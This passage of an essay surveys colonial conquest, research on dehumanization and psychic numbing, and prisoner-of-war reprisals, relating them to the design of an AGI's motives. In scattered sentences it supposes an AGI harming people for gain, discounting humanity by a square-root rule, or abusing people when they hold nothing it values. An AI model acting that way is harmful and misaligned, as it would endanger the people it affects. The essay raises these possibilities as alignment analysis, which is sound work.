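Settlers sent a third of the able-bodied Taíno men to the gold mines for up to ten months a year. Those men grew no food and saw little of their wives, and Spaniards took many Taíno women as concubines. In 1514, children under 14 made up only a tenth of the population. Livi Bacci also estimates the burden on the food supply, assuming 150,000 Taíno, 12,000 of them in the mines, and 3,000 colonists who each ate as much as three Taíno. The Taíno grew almost no surplus, so on these assumptions those outside the mines lost about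 18% of their food. (Livi Bacci gives 36%, but his formula counts the same loss twice.) The burden would have been light if the island had held ten times as many people, which is one reason scholars who believe the population was very large before 1492 tend to blame disease.

Other regions differed. In *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, Livi-Bacci (2006) finds that civil wars caused most of the damage in Peru during the first two decades of Spanish rule, while the Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics. Disease probably killed more people across the continent than anything else, but nobody has a reliable total for deaths from violence and forced labor. The causes also overlap, because hungry and exhausted people die of infections they might otherwise survive.

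### Las Casas and the New Laws

Bartolomé de las Casas sailed to Hispaniola in 1502, by his own account to escape poverty (Real Academia de la Historia, *Bartolomé de las Casas*). He became a farmer and later a priest. As a chaplain he saw the bloody conquest of Cuba in 1513, and the next year he gave up his encomienda and began to denounce the system as slavery. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Bartolomé de Las Casas*, he also proposed using enslaved Africans. He later regretted this bitterly, but for a time his moral circle had widened to include one group of victims at another's expense.

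Las Casas lobbied the Spanish court for decades, and in 1542 Charles V issued the New Laws. Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542* translates the main provisions. Nobody could enslave an Indigenous person, even for rebellion, and judges had to free slaves whose holders had no lawful title. Officials and monasteries lost their encomiendas at once. Governors could grant no new ones, and when an encomendero died, the people he held would pass to the crown. Many divers had died in the pearl fisheries, and Charles ordered the fishing to stop if the deaths could not be prevented. He valued the divers' lives above the profit.

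The laws would also have made the king the only lord of his Indigenous subjects and the collector of their tribute. He had good reason to fear that encomenderos would become a hereditary nobility too far away to control, so his motives for supporting the laws were both self-interested and moral.

Charles sent Blasco Núñez Vela to Peru as viceroy to enforce the laws. *The War of Quito* (Cieza de León, 1913), a translated chronicle by a Spaniard who knew many of those involved, describes how badly this went. In Panama the viceroy ordered settlers to send home the Peruvians they had brought there, and many died on the ships. His judges advised him not to mention the laws until he controlled Peru. Rodrigo de Contreras, a former governor of Nicaragua, told him he had taken ordinances to his own province and left them unpublished for more than a year. The viceroy said his cloak and sword would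 be enough for all Peru. When the settlers heard that the laws were coming, they began extorting as much gold as they could from Indigenous people while they still had the chance.

Gonzalo Pizarro, a brother of Peru's conqueror, led the settlers in revolt. Another encyclopedia entry, *Núñez Vela, Blasco (?–1546)*, records that the rebels defeated and killed the viceroy near Quito on 18 January 1546. Three months earlier, Charles had repealed the clause that stopped encomenderos from passing on their grants, giving up much of the law the viceroy was trying to enforce. Charles's next envoy, Pedro de la Gasca, defeated Pizarro in 1548, had him executed, and gave encomiendas to settlers who had come over to the king's side.

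The settlers then tried to buy what they had fought for. *Lo que piden los indios* (Lamana, 2023) describes their 1554 offer of around seven million pesos to make the encomiendas permanent. In 1560 Las Casas and another Dominican friar made a counter-offer on behalf of Andean lords and their communities, promising 100,000 ducats more than whatever the settlers would pay. Communities around Cuzco also held their own assemblies and sent representatives to Lima. The king never made the grants permanent. Unlike the Taíno, the people of the Andes produced enough wealth to bid for their own protection.

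Over time the crown took control of many encomiendas and replaced labor dues with cash tribute, according to Macmillan's *Indigenous Population Loss and Economic Exploitation*. But officials short of workers then set up their own labor drafts. From the 1570s, the draft in Peru sent roughly 13,000 men a year to the silver mines at Potosí, and the crown took about a fifth of the silver. Illegal slavery also continued. The historian Andrés Reséndez, interviewed in ICT's *The Other Slavery*, estimates that between 2.5 and 5 million Indigenous people became slaves in the Americas between 1492 and 1900, a range he calls very preliminary.

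In 1544 the Spanish crown could not have enforced the New Laws against thousands of armed men in the Andes. But distance doesn't explain the forced labor at Potosí. A government able to march thousands of men to the mine every year could also have stopped others from doing so, and instead it chose to have the silver mined.

### The debate at Valladolid

Charles had doubts, and in April 1550 he halted new conquests while a panel of theologians and officials considered whether war was a just way to spread Christianity. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, the humanist scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued from Aristotle that Indigenous Americans were natural slaves, as inferior to Spaniards as children are to adults, and Las Casas replied for five days. Most Spaniards took human sacrifice as proof of barbarism, but Las Casas defended it as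 a sign of religious feeling.

According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, Sepúlveda also thought Spanish rule would benefit the conquered more than the conquerors, because he considered virtue and true religion worth more than gold. Thomas Dew made much the same argument for slavery in Virginia nearly three centuries later.

The panel met again in 1551 but never announced a verdict, and both men claimed to have won. Conquest resumed, and in 1573 Philip II banned the word "conquest" from the rules for new expeditions and recommended "pacification" instead.

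EHNE notes that theologians and missionaries generally agreed with Las Casas that Indigenous people could reason. Officials could therefore accept that the people of the Andes had rational minds and souls and still draft them to work in the mines. Denying that they could reason helped the conquerors justify themselves, but the forced labor system did not depend on it.

### Tasmania

British colonists in Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, wanted pasture and had little need of Aboriginal labor because Britain sent them convicts. Their official instructions were humane from the start. The government told David Collins, who founded Hobart in 1804, to win the goodwill of the Aboriginal people and have colonists "live in amity and kindness with them". In 1824 Governor George Arthur proclaimed that the law protected Aboriginal people as it did everyone else.

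Meanwhile, the government kept granting colonists the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted. The colonial population grew from about 2,000 in 1817 to more than 23,000 in 1830, and the number of sheep grew much faster. Colonists also abducted women and children. By the mid-1820s Aboriginal groups were attacking farms, and colonists were killing them in raids on their camps, often at night.

Arthur gave up the policy of protection in stages. In 1826 he allowed colonists to treat attackers as open enemies. In 1828 he ordered Aboriginal people out of the settled districts, then declared martial law there. In 1830 he offered a bounty for captives and sent about 2,200 men across the island in a human chain, the "Black Line", which caught two people. Historians estimate that colonists killed between 600 and 900 Aboriginal people in the war, and Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists.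 The courts hanged four Aboriginal men in 1825 and 1826 but almost never punished a colonist for killing an Aboriginal person.

In November 1830 the minister responsible for the colonies, George Murray, warned Arthur that a policy aimed at the extinction of the Aboriginal people would leave an "indelible stain" on the British government. Murray evidently cared how Britain would look, but he did not order Arthur to give back any land. Protecting Aboriginal people would have meant closing the pastures to settlers, and the government never ordered that.

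Between 1830 and 1835, George Augustus Robinson, a builder working for Arthur, persuaded most of the survivors to leave for islands in Bass Strait, and believed he was rescuing them. About 200 people went to Flinders Island, where many died of lung diseases, and only 47 were alive when the government moved them again in 1847. Today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend largely from women who had lived with seal hunters on the islands.

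### The Moriori

Conquerors did not need a theory of race to treat people this way. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, shared ancestors with the Māori and spoke a related language. In late 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship, armed with muskets. Other Māori had driven them out of their homeland in Taranaki.

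The roughly 1,700 Moriori on the islands outnumbered the newcomers, but an old law they traced to an ancestor called Nunuku forbade them to kill. At a council, some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the Moriori decided to keep the law. The invaders killed around 300 people and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. One of the conquerors later told a court set up by the British colony that they had taken possession according to custom, and in 1870 the court awarded the conquerors more than 97% of the land.

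The Moriori's refusal to kill did nothing to restrain people who had suffered conquest themselves. Nor did having been victims make the invaders gentler.

### Labor and land

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe gave the best-known explanation of why some conquerors keep a people and others remove them, in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006). Colonisers who want labor need the conquered people alive and obedient, but settler colonists come to stay and want the land, so its inhabitants are in the way. Wolfe calls the result a "logic of elimination", which includes killing, expulsion, the removal of children and any rule that reduces the number of people who count as Indigenous.

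Wolfe's evidence includes how the United States classified people. Anyone with one Black ancestor counted as Black, which enlarged the enslaved workforce. When Native Americans married outsiders, officials counted their children as less Native, which reduced the number of people with a claim to land.

South Africa is a difficult case for Wolfe's theory. White settlers stayed for good and took most of the land, and a 1913 law left Africans only about 7% of the country's land. Yet the settlers' farms and gold mines depended on African workers, and Africans remained the great majority of the population. The Māori conquerors of the Chathams likewise took the land and kept the survivors as slaves. If these are mixed cases, the label "settler colony" explains less than what the conquerors wanted from particular people at a particular time, so Wolfe's distinction works better for motives than for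 whole colonies.

### Peoples who kept their land

Some weaker peoples resisted conquest for a long time. In southern Chile the Mapuche adopted Spanish horses, killed a Spanish governor in 1598 and destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River within a few years. Spain made peace in 1641 and accepted the river as the frontier. The Mapuche kept most of their independence for more than two centuries, until the Chilean army occupied their land between 1861 and 1883.

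Trade, like cavalry, could protect Indigenous peoples from displacement. The Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in northern Canada from 1670, needed Cree and other hunters to stay on the land, so it had little reason to displace them. This protection ended when Canada acquired the company's territory in 1870 and wanted the prairies for farms.

A rival power sometimes helped people threatened with conquest. Moshoeshoe, king of the Basotho in southern Africa, fought from mountain strongholds and bought guns, but Boer settlers still took much of his best farmland. In 1868 he got Britain to annex the rest. When the Cape Colony later tried to disarm the Basotho, they fought it to a stalemate and returned to direct British rule. Their country became independent in 1966 as Lesotho.

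Treaties lasted about as long as the conditions that produced them. When Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840, Māori outnumbered the settlers by perhaps forty to one, and the English text guaranteed them their land. By the 1860s the settlers were the majority, and the colonial government went to war and confiscated more than a million hectares. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States and won a Supreme Court case against Georgia in 1832, but Georgia still gave away their land by lottery. In 1838 American soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee west, and thousands died.

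Arthur later called it "a fatal error" that Britain had made no treaty in Tasmania. A treaty might have slowed the colonists. But the Aboriginal Tasmanians lacked what had made colonisers keep their promises elsewhere: guns, trade the colonists needed and a rival empire to call on.

Some conquered peoples survived because their labor was useful, but this protection did not last. Cattle stations in northern Australia ran on Aboriginal labor, often for little more than rations. When a tribunal ordered equal wages from 1968, many owners dismissed their Aboriginal workers and evicted whole communities. A South African government circular of 1967 told officials to send Africans to the "homelands", the territories reserved for them, once they were "no longer fit for work or superfluous in the labour market". Conquered people can be in danger because they are useful or because they are in the way,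 and the same people can face both dangers in turn. The Taíno died largely because colonists wanted their labor, while colonists in Tasmania wanted only the Aboriginal people's land.

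## Experiments on why empathy fails

Historians can record what conquerors and slaveowners said about their victims, but they can seldom tell whether those beliefs made the cruelty easier or came afterwards to justify it. Psychologists can sometimes tell which by giving information to only some people, then comparing how each group describes or treats the victims. They mostly measure ratings, imagined choices and gifts of a few dollars, so their results are only indirect evidence about massacres. Much of their work concerns two explanations for why empathy fails. People may see the victims as less than human, or there may be too many victims to feel for.

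### Seeing people as animals or machines

In *Dehumanization* (2006), the Australian psychologist Nick Haslam described two forms of dehumanization. He and his colleagues had asked people which traits set humans apart from other species and which are most typical of humans. The first list included civility, refinement, rationality and moral sense. In what Haslam calls animalistic dehumanization, people think a group lacks these traits and see its members as like animals. The second list included warmth, emotional depth and openness. In mechanistic dehumanization, people think a group lacks these traits and see its members as like objects or robots.

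People can deny a group one kind of trait without denying it the other. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which Anglo-Australians rated ethnic Chinese people above their own group on the first list and below it on the second. It also cites research on earthquakes in Haiti and Japan, in which Italians tended to deny Haitians the first kind of trait and the Japanese the second. In both cases, Italians who did this more were less willing to help the victims.

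Kteily and colleagues measured a blunter kind of dehumanization. They showed 172 Americans the familiar picture of human evolution, with an ape at one end and an upright human at the other, and asked "how evolved you consider the average member of each group to be". Participants answered with sliders scored from 0 to 100. On average, they put Europeans and Japanese people about level with Americans, Arabs 10.6 points lower and Muslims 14.0 points lower. The wording might have encouraged participants to rank people, so the researchers showed another 96 Americans the picture with no instructions. This group still put Muslims about 13 points below Americans.

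The first group also completed a standard empathy questionnaire, which covers concern for unfortunate people and willingness to see another's point of view. None of its four scores predicted how far below Americans a participant placed other groups, but agreement that superior groups should dominate inferior ones predicted it strongly. Americans who described themselves as empathetic were no less likely to rank Muslims and Arabs low, which gives some reason to doubt that human-style empathy alone would make an AGI respect everyone.

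The meaning of a low score is less clear. Bruneau (2018) thinks people probably use the scale metaphorically, to express the view that some groups are superior to others. *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants* asked Americans to explain their low ratings of illegal immigrants. Some did see the immigrants as less than human, others thought they deserved harm, and some took their ratings back. The scale seems to measure contempt more reliably than beliefs about who is human.

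Contempt can still matter. Kteily and colleagues found that Americans' ratings became more dehumanizing immediately after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, as did British people's after two Muslim men murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in Woolwich that year. People who dehumanized Muslims or Arabs more also gave more support to torture and violent retaliation. Because the ratings changed in response to the attacks, this increase in dehumanization can't have caused the conflict, though it may have made people readier to continue it.

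### Learning of one's own side's killings

People may also dehumanize others because of what their own side has done. *Not quite human* (Castano and Giner-Sorolla, 2006) tested this with a subtler measure, infrahumanization, which means crediting one's own group with more uniquely human emotions than another group. People tend to think that only humans feel emotions such as nostalgia and guilt, while animals also feel fear and pleasure.

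Castano and Giner-Sorolla ran three experiments, in which humans read about aliens, British people about Aboriginal Australians, and white Americans about Native Americans. Participants attributed less humanity to the victims of mass killing when the researchers led them to see their own group as responsible. Learning only that many of the victims had died did not have this effect. These participants also felt more collective guilt, but those who felt guiltier did not dehumanize the victims more or less. Castano and Giner-Sorolla suggest that dehumanizing victims helps people recover their peace of mind, and that the same people may also support reparations.

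None of the participants had killed anyone, so their dehumanizing view of the victims could not have made the killing easier, and it looks like an excuse instead. Similarly, if settlers called a conquered people savages, a historian can't assume that the settlers thought so before the conquest.

*To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* (Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues, 2025) challenges this measure. The researchers had 600 people rate 250 emotion words, then examined the words used in 152 studies. In 79.6% of the studies, the uniquely human emotions also sounded kinder than the ones people share with animals. A participant who simply thinks their own group is nicer would therefore seem to be denying the other group's humanity.

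Bunce and colleagues asked 140 right-wing Christians in Britain to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly Christians and Muslims feel various emotions.

| Word list | Emotions | Christians | Muslims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniquely human emotions sound kinder | Uniquely human | 70.2 | 60.6 | 9.6 |
| Uniquely human emotions sound kinder | Shared with animals | 63.9 | 63.2 | 0.7 |
| Both kinds sound equally kind | Uniquely human | 66.7 | 62.1 | 4.6 |
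| Both kinds sound equally kind | Shared with animals | 65.7 | 61.4 | 4.3 |

With the first list, participants appeared to deny Muslims uniquely human emotions in particular. With the second, they attributed more emotion to Christians than to Muslims, whether or not the emotions were uniquely human, and the signs of infrahumanization disappeared.

This weakens Castano and Giner-Sorolla's claim that people denied the victims' humanity. But Kteily and colleagues note that, besides emotions, the measure also asked whether Native Americans had been "basically wild creatures" before white people arrived. Even if participants only came to like the victims less, they did so after learning that their own side had killed them, so the result would still be evidence of self-justification.

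Different measures of dehumanization also agree poorly. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* (2026) reports that the correlations between them range from none to moderate. In one study, Americans rated obese people as less evolved than others but credited them with as many uniquely human emotions. The term "dehumanization" may cover several different attitudes.

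### Enemies with human vices

The psychologist Harriet Over doubts that perpetrators see their victims as less than human, even in the worst cases. In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019), she points out that Nazi propagandists who called Jews parasites also called them criminals and traitors, often in the same text. One piece from 1939 describes Jews as weeds and worms but also as swindlers, thieves and deceivers, accusations that only make sense against humans. Over argues that propagandists attributed human vices such as spite and cunning to Jews, and that this put Jews in greater danger than if they had been thought mindless.

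She also disputes that comparing people to animals shows how the speaker sees them. Hutu propagandists called Tutsis snakes before the Rwandan genocide, but American revolutionaries chose a rattlesnake to represent themselves. Being seen as an animal doesn't always lead to harm either, because people treat some animals with great care.

*Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Paladino and Haslam, 2021) replied that Over was attacking a straw man. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) explains that most psychologists who study dehumanization treat it as a matter of degree. A person can credit a group with cunning and still think it lacks warmth or moral sense. The paper also argues that people have to notice a mind before they can play it down, so they can recognise victims as human and still dehumanize them.

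Some people do play down others' minds without hostility. In *Animalization*, the philosopher Aleksy Tarasenko-Struc cites Malcolm X's account of the white couple who ran the detention home where he lived at thirteen. They talked about him in front of him as if he were a pet canary, and he wrote that "it just never dawned upon them that I could understand". Over's objection is weak here, because the couple did not see him as wicked or cunning. It is much stronger against the idea that people who commit genocide have to think of their victims as animals.

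Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham offered a way to reconcile the two sides in 2017. They distinguish violence for gain, such as shooting someone to take their money, from violence that the attacker thinks the victim deserves. Across five experiments, dehumanizing the victims made people more willing to support violence for gain, but not violence they thought was deserved. In one of the studies, according to Over, people who saw less capacity for planning, love and pain in sweatshop workers were more willing to accept sweatshop labor. The researchers explain in Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them* that someone who wants a victim to suffer for a wrong needs that victim to be able to think and feel, because there would be no point in punishing a creature that could not understand why it was suffering.

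Evidence is mixed on whether dehumanizing offenders makes people want to punish them more. In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, people who dehumanized criminals more wanted harsher sentences, regardless of how outraged they were or how much they liked the offender. But *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024), as its title indicates, attributes these decisions to the belief that offenders have bad characters. If that is right, people who want to punish offenders mostly see them as humans who behave badly.

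Rai and colleagues' distinction matters for Byrnes's plan to leave the two enemy rewards out of an AGI. Without them, an AGI would have less reason to want people to suffer, but it could still harm people for gain if it cared too little about them. It might also have some motive for moral violence, because Byrnes would keep Approval Reward. That reward leads people to enforce norms and so, presumably, to punish those who break them.

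### Words for minds in Nazi propaganda

In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) looked for denial of mind in the propaganda of people who went on to commit genocide. They collected 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda in English translation, published between November 1927 and April 1945, and extracted the passages about Jews, which came to about 57,000 words. They then used software to count words for experience (feeling), such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and words for agency (thought and intention), such as "plan" and "think".

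Landry and colleagues date the start of the Holocaust to July 1941. Over the nearly fourteen years before then, words for experience became rarer in propaganda passages about Jews, falling by about 0.004 percentage points a month, or roughly two-thirds of a word in every hundred over the whole period. These words became more common in other passages from the same propaganda, so the decline was not general. This is what one would expect if denying the victims' feelings helped prepare the way for murder.

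After July 1941, the share of words for agency in Nazi propaganda about Jews rose by 0.47 percentage points. Words such as "plans" and "evil" became more common, and Landry and colleagues suggest that the propagandists were portraying Jews as demons, both subhuman and capable of elaborate schemes. They think this portrayal may have given the killers a justification, or reflected fear as the war turned against Germany. But the share also rose by 0.45 points in passages that were not about Jews, so most of the rise may have come from a general change in wartime propaganda.

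Landry and colleagues acknowledge that the data are thin. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and the gaps were much worse before the Holocaust, when 81% of the months were missing. A single researcher selected the passages. The study is useful evidence that propagandists said less about Jews' feelings as genocide approached, but it can't show that this change made anyone more willing to kill.

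Experiments in which researchers control what participants hear are better evidence of cause. In a 1975 study by Albert Bandura and two colleagues, participants gave what they believed were stronger electric shocks to people whom the experimenter had described in dehumanizing terms. Together with Rai's experiments, this suggests that dehumanization can make it easier to harm others. Castano and Giner-Sorolla's results suggest that people can also dehumanize others to excuse harm already done. Both probably happen, and they could reinforce each other if people who excuse one attack find the next one easier.

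Dehumanization is a less convincing explanation of why people start exploiting others. The prospect of land in Tasmania and of silver at the Potosí mines was enough of a motive without dehumanization.

### One child or a million

People can also fail to help victims whose humanity they fully accept. The American psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *"If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act"* (2007) that this happens partly because large numbers don't produce feeling. He calls the result psychic numbing. Images and stories of individuals move people to help, but each additional victim affects them less as the total grows.

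As an illustration, a person's concern could be modeled as the square root of the number of people in danger, though real people's concern need not follow such a neat rule.

| People in danger | Total concern | Concern per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

If concern grows with the square root of the number of people in danger, a million people matter only a thousand times as much as one. The value of saving someone also depends on how many others are in danger. Suppose an aid agency could save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000. Concern would fall from about 104.9 to 80.6, so the rescue would be worth 24.3 units. In a camp of 250,000, saving the same number would reduce concern from 500 to about 495.5, a value of only 4.5 units. David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people about camps of these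 sizes and found that they valued saving 4,500 lives more in the smaller one.

An AGI that valued people by this rule would value all 8 billion humans together about as much as 90,000 people considered one at a time. It might protect an individual it was talking to and still give up humanity for something it valued only moderately.

Some experiments suggest that concern can fall as numbers grow, contrary to the square-root rule. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes how Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to help pay for a drug that would save either one child or eight. People offered about the same in both cases when they had no details about the children. When the researchers provided the single child's name, age and picture, donations for that child rose sharply, apparently because participants felt more empathy.

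Attention may be part of the explanation. In an experiment described in the same chapter, people felt less empathy for a child in a photograph when pictures of other children appeared alongside. According to the chapter, the photograph of a drowned Syrian boy on a Turkish beach in September 2015 also raised public concern and donations more than reports of hundreds of thousands of deaths had. Slovic and colleagues later found that the increase in concern was short-lived.

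### The identifiable victim

In the best-known experiments on this subject, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then gave them the chance to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger, and others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. In one of the experiments, those who read about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.14. This preference for helping a particular person over an anonymous group is called the identifiable-victim effect. Participants who received both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to reduce their sympathy for the girl.

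In another experiment, the researchers told some participants about the effect before asking them to donate. The warning barely changed gifts to the anonymous victims, from $1.17 to $1.26, but cut gifts to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36. Thinking about the effect made people more consistent, mainly because they gave less to the child.

A later meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) found a much weaker effect, with an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. That accounts for about a quarter of 1% of the variation. The effect was clearest when the victim was a single poor child, shown in a photograph, who was not to blame for needing help.

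Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) then repeated two of the original experiments with about 1,000 participants and found no identifiable-victim effect. They also reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis and concluded that journals had probably published positive results more often than negative ones. Participants in the replication only imagined donating, whereas the original participants gave real money, so there could still be an effect on real donations. But a very small or non-existent effect now seems more likely than the large one Small and colleagues reported.

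This result weakens the claim that people care more about one named child than about millions of strangers. But if participants offer about as much for one girl as for millions of hungry people, their generosity still barely responds to scale. Psychic numbing therefore has better support than the identifiable-victim effect, although Slovic combined the two to explain why people ignore genocide.

### Choosing not to feel

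The limits on empathy may depend on what people want. In *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, the psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that people often avoid empathy because it would cost them money, distress them or make it harder to compete. He cites an experiment by Laura Shaw, Daniel Batson and Matthew Todd (1994) in which people chose between two appeals on behalf of a homeless man. Those who expected the man to need a lot of their time were less likely to choose the appeal designed to arouse empathy.

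Zaki finds such results hopeful because motives can change. Lonely people pay closer attention to what others feel, and people who believe their peers value empathy show more of it, even toward outsiders. The second finding fits Byrnes's view that Approval Reward can support sympathy in a community that admires it.

But strengthening social feelings may not be enough to help outsiders. Vaes and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults who took oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, saw their own group as more human than another group. Results with oxytocin often fail to replicate, so this is weak evidence by itself, but Zaki also accepts that close ties within a group can encourage aggression toward others. An engineer who gave an AGI a strong attachment to its companions would need to make sure it counted people as companions.

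Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) tested whether motivation could also explain why people feel less for larger numbers of victims. They showed participants either one or eight children from Darfur, the Sudanese region where a government-backed campaign had killed hundreds of thousands of people. Participants who expected to be asked for a donation felt less compassion for eight children than for one, but those who did not expect a request showed no such drop. In a second experiment, only people who were good at controlling their emotions showed the drop. In a third, the researchers told some participants to suppress their feelings and others to let themselves feel, and only the first group showed it.

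Cameron and Payne concluded that people expect the needs of a large group to overwhelm them, so they damp their feelings in advance. Maier and colleagues failed to replicate earlier work on helping, so this result also needs a large replication. If it holds, it supports Byrnes's suggestion that people look away from suffering partly because sympathy makes looking unpleasant.

Slovic's and Cameron's explanations lead to different expectations about an AGI. If people feel little for a million victims because they can't picture so many, a more capable mind might avoid the problem by picturing each one. If they dampen their feelings to avoid what helping would demand of them, greater ability could make matters worse. In Cameron and Payne's second experiment, the people who felt less for eight children than for one were those with the most control over their emotions, and an AGI might have far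 more control than they did.

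## Prisoners of war

A soldier who surrenders goes within minutes from trying to kill his captors to depending on them for food. Sympathy alone may not protect him, because in Byrnes's theory an enemy's suffering can feel good. But unlike pigs and slaves, he often has an army that holds some of his captors' comrades. The Geneva Convention of 1929 also required captors to treat prisoners humanely and banned reprisals against them, and a stricter convention replaced it in 1949.

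### Death rates in the Second World War

A prisoner's chance of surviving the Second World War depended heavily on which army he belonged to and which one captured him.

| Prisoners | Captor | Captured | Died | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | Germany | About 5.7 million | About 3.3 million | 58% |
| British and American | Germany and Italy | 235,473 | 9,348 | 4% |
| German | Soviet Union (Soviet records) | About 2.4 million | About 357,000 | 15% |
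| German | Soviet Union (West German estimate) | About 3.1 million | About 1.1 million | 35% |
| Western Allied | Japan | 132,134 | 35,756 | 27% |

The first row comes from the German historian Christian Streit, who started with the German army's count of captures. He subtracted about 930,000 men still in the camps in January 1945, about a million whom Germany had released (mostly to work for its forces), and about 500,000 who had escaped or been freed by the Red Army. Almost all the rest had died. Lower estimates start at about 2.5 million deaths, which would still be more than four in ten of those captured.

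The figures for British, American and other Western prisoners come from the Allied tribunal that tried Japan's leaders in Tokyo. They are based on the Allies' own service records and are fairly reliable, but they leave out Chinese soldiers, whom Japanese troops often killed on capture.

The two estimates for German prisoners differ because Soviet camps counted only the men they registered. Many died on the march or on trains before reaching a camp. A West German commission of historians tried to count these men using missing-person records and the accounts of returning prisoners, but some of the missing had probably died in battle.

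Germany is both one of the least lethal captors in this table and the most lethal. The same government ran both sets of camps in the same years, so neither German culture nor a general shortage of food can explain the difference in death rates.

### Restraint as a repeated game

Fear of retaliation can restrain a captor who feels no sympathy. Suppose two countries at war each hold some of the other's soldiers, and each government decides every month whether to treat its prisoners decently or abuse them. A government gains 2 units a month in saved food and forced labor if it abuses its prisoners, and loses 5 units a month if the enemy abuses its own soldiers. The table shows one government's result for one month.

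| | Enemy is decent | Enemy abuses |
|---|---|---|
| Own side is decent | 0 | −5 |
| Own side abuses | 2 | −3 |

Abuse leaves a government 2 units better off whatever the enemy does. If the war were certain to end after a month, both governments would abuse their prisoners and end up with −3, although each would have preferred 0.

Now suppose that the war has a 90% chance each month of continuing for another. Each government treats its prisoners decently until the other abuses prisoners, then abuses its own for the rest of the war. A government that keeps treating prisoners decently gets 0. One that abuses them gains 2 units immediately but loses 3 in every later month. The war will last nine more months on average, so the abusing government can expect to lose 27 units, for a net of −25. Decent treatment is now the better choice, even for a government that doesn't care about the enemy's soldiers.

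In this game, a captor does better by not abusing prisoners when its monthly gain from abuse is smaller than the monthly harm to its own men multiplied by the chance that the war goes on. Here the gain is 2 and the product is 5 × 0.9, or 4.5. Near the end of a war, when the chance of another month might be only 30%, the product falls to 1.5 and the captor does better by abusing prisoners. If the enemy holds no prisoners, the harm is zero and the captor gains 2 units every month from abuse. An AGI might be in this position if people held nothing it valued. The result is the same if a government doesn't care what happens to its captured soldiers or is sure the enemy will never retaliate.

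Real governments also misjudge each other. One guard's crime can look like official policy, and under the strict rule above, that mistake would ruin every prisoner's treatment for the rest of the war. A government can avoid this by responding to a violation in kind and stopping when the enemy stops. Both sides also need a shared definition of a violation, which a treaty can supply.

### Lincoln's retaliation order

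In May 1863, during the American Civil War, the Confederate Congress authorized the execution of white officers who led Black troops, and it told the army to hand captured Black soldiers over to state authorities. As a result, according to Public Discourse (2013), Confederates enslaved some captured Black soldiers and killed others.

Abraham Lincoln had already used hostages that summer. The Union had executed two Confederate captains as spies, and the Confederates chose two Union captains by lot to execute in return. A letter in the House Divided archive shows that on 15 July Lincoln ordered W. H. Lee, a son of Confederate general Robert E. Lee, and another officer into close confinement. The Confederates did not execute the two Union captains, and the two sides later exchanged the prisoners.

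Lincoln's *Executive Order* of 30 July extended the threat to cover the treatment of Black soldiers. The Union would execute a Confederate prisoner for every Union soldier killed in violation of the laws of war. For every Union soldier enslaved, it would put a Confederate prisoner to hard labor until the Confederates released the soldier.

Retaliating with forced labor worked at least once. In October 1864 the Confederates were making Black prisoners dig fortifications under fire near Richmond. The Union general Benjamin Butler put Confederate prisoners to work under fire in response. The Confederates then withdrew the Black prisoners, and Butler withdrew his.

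The threat of execution was less credible. Lincoln told Frederick Douglass that he could not bear to hang men for what others had done, and that nobody could tell where retaliation would end. In April 1864 Confederate troops killed many Black soldiers who were trying to surrender at Fort Pillow in Tennessee. Lincoln's cabinet debated a response, but he executed nobody in retaliation. His scruples were admirable, but they weakened the deterrent. His early biographer Josiah Holland, quoted by Mr. Lincoln and Freedom, doubted that a president who couldn't keep white prisoners from starving could do much for Black ones.

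### The shackling dispute of 1942

In August 1942 a mostly Canadian force raided the French port of Dieppe, and the Germans captured 1,946 Canadians. They also found orders to tie up German prisoners. In early October, British commandos on the Channel Island of Sark bound five Germans and shot some who tried to escape. According to Legion Magazine, guards tied up the Dieppe prisoners at one large camp on 8 October.

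Britain had threatened to match the number, and at noon on 10 October it handcuffed 107 German officers and 1,269 men, according to a London report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. Germany then shackled three times as many. The 1929 convention banned reprisals, so both governments were breaking it. They disagreed about whether the original act was a violation, since the convention was unclear about whether soldiers could bind prisoners during a raid.

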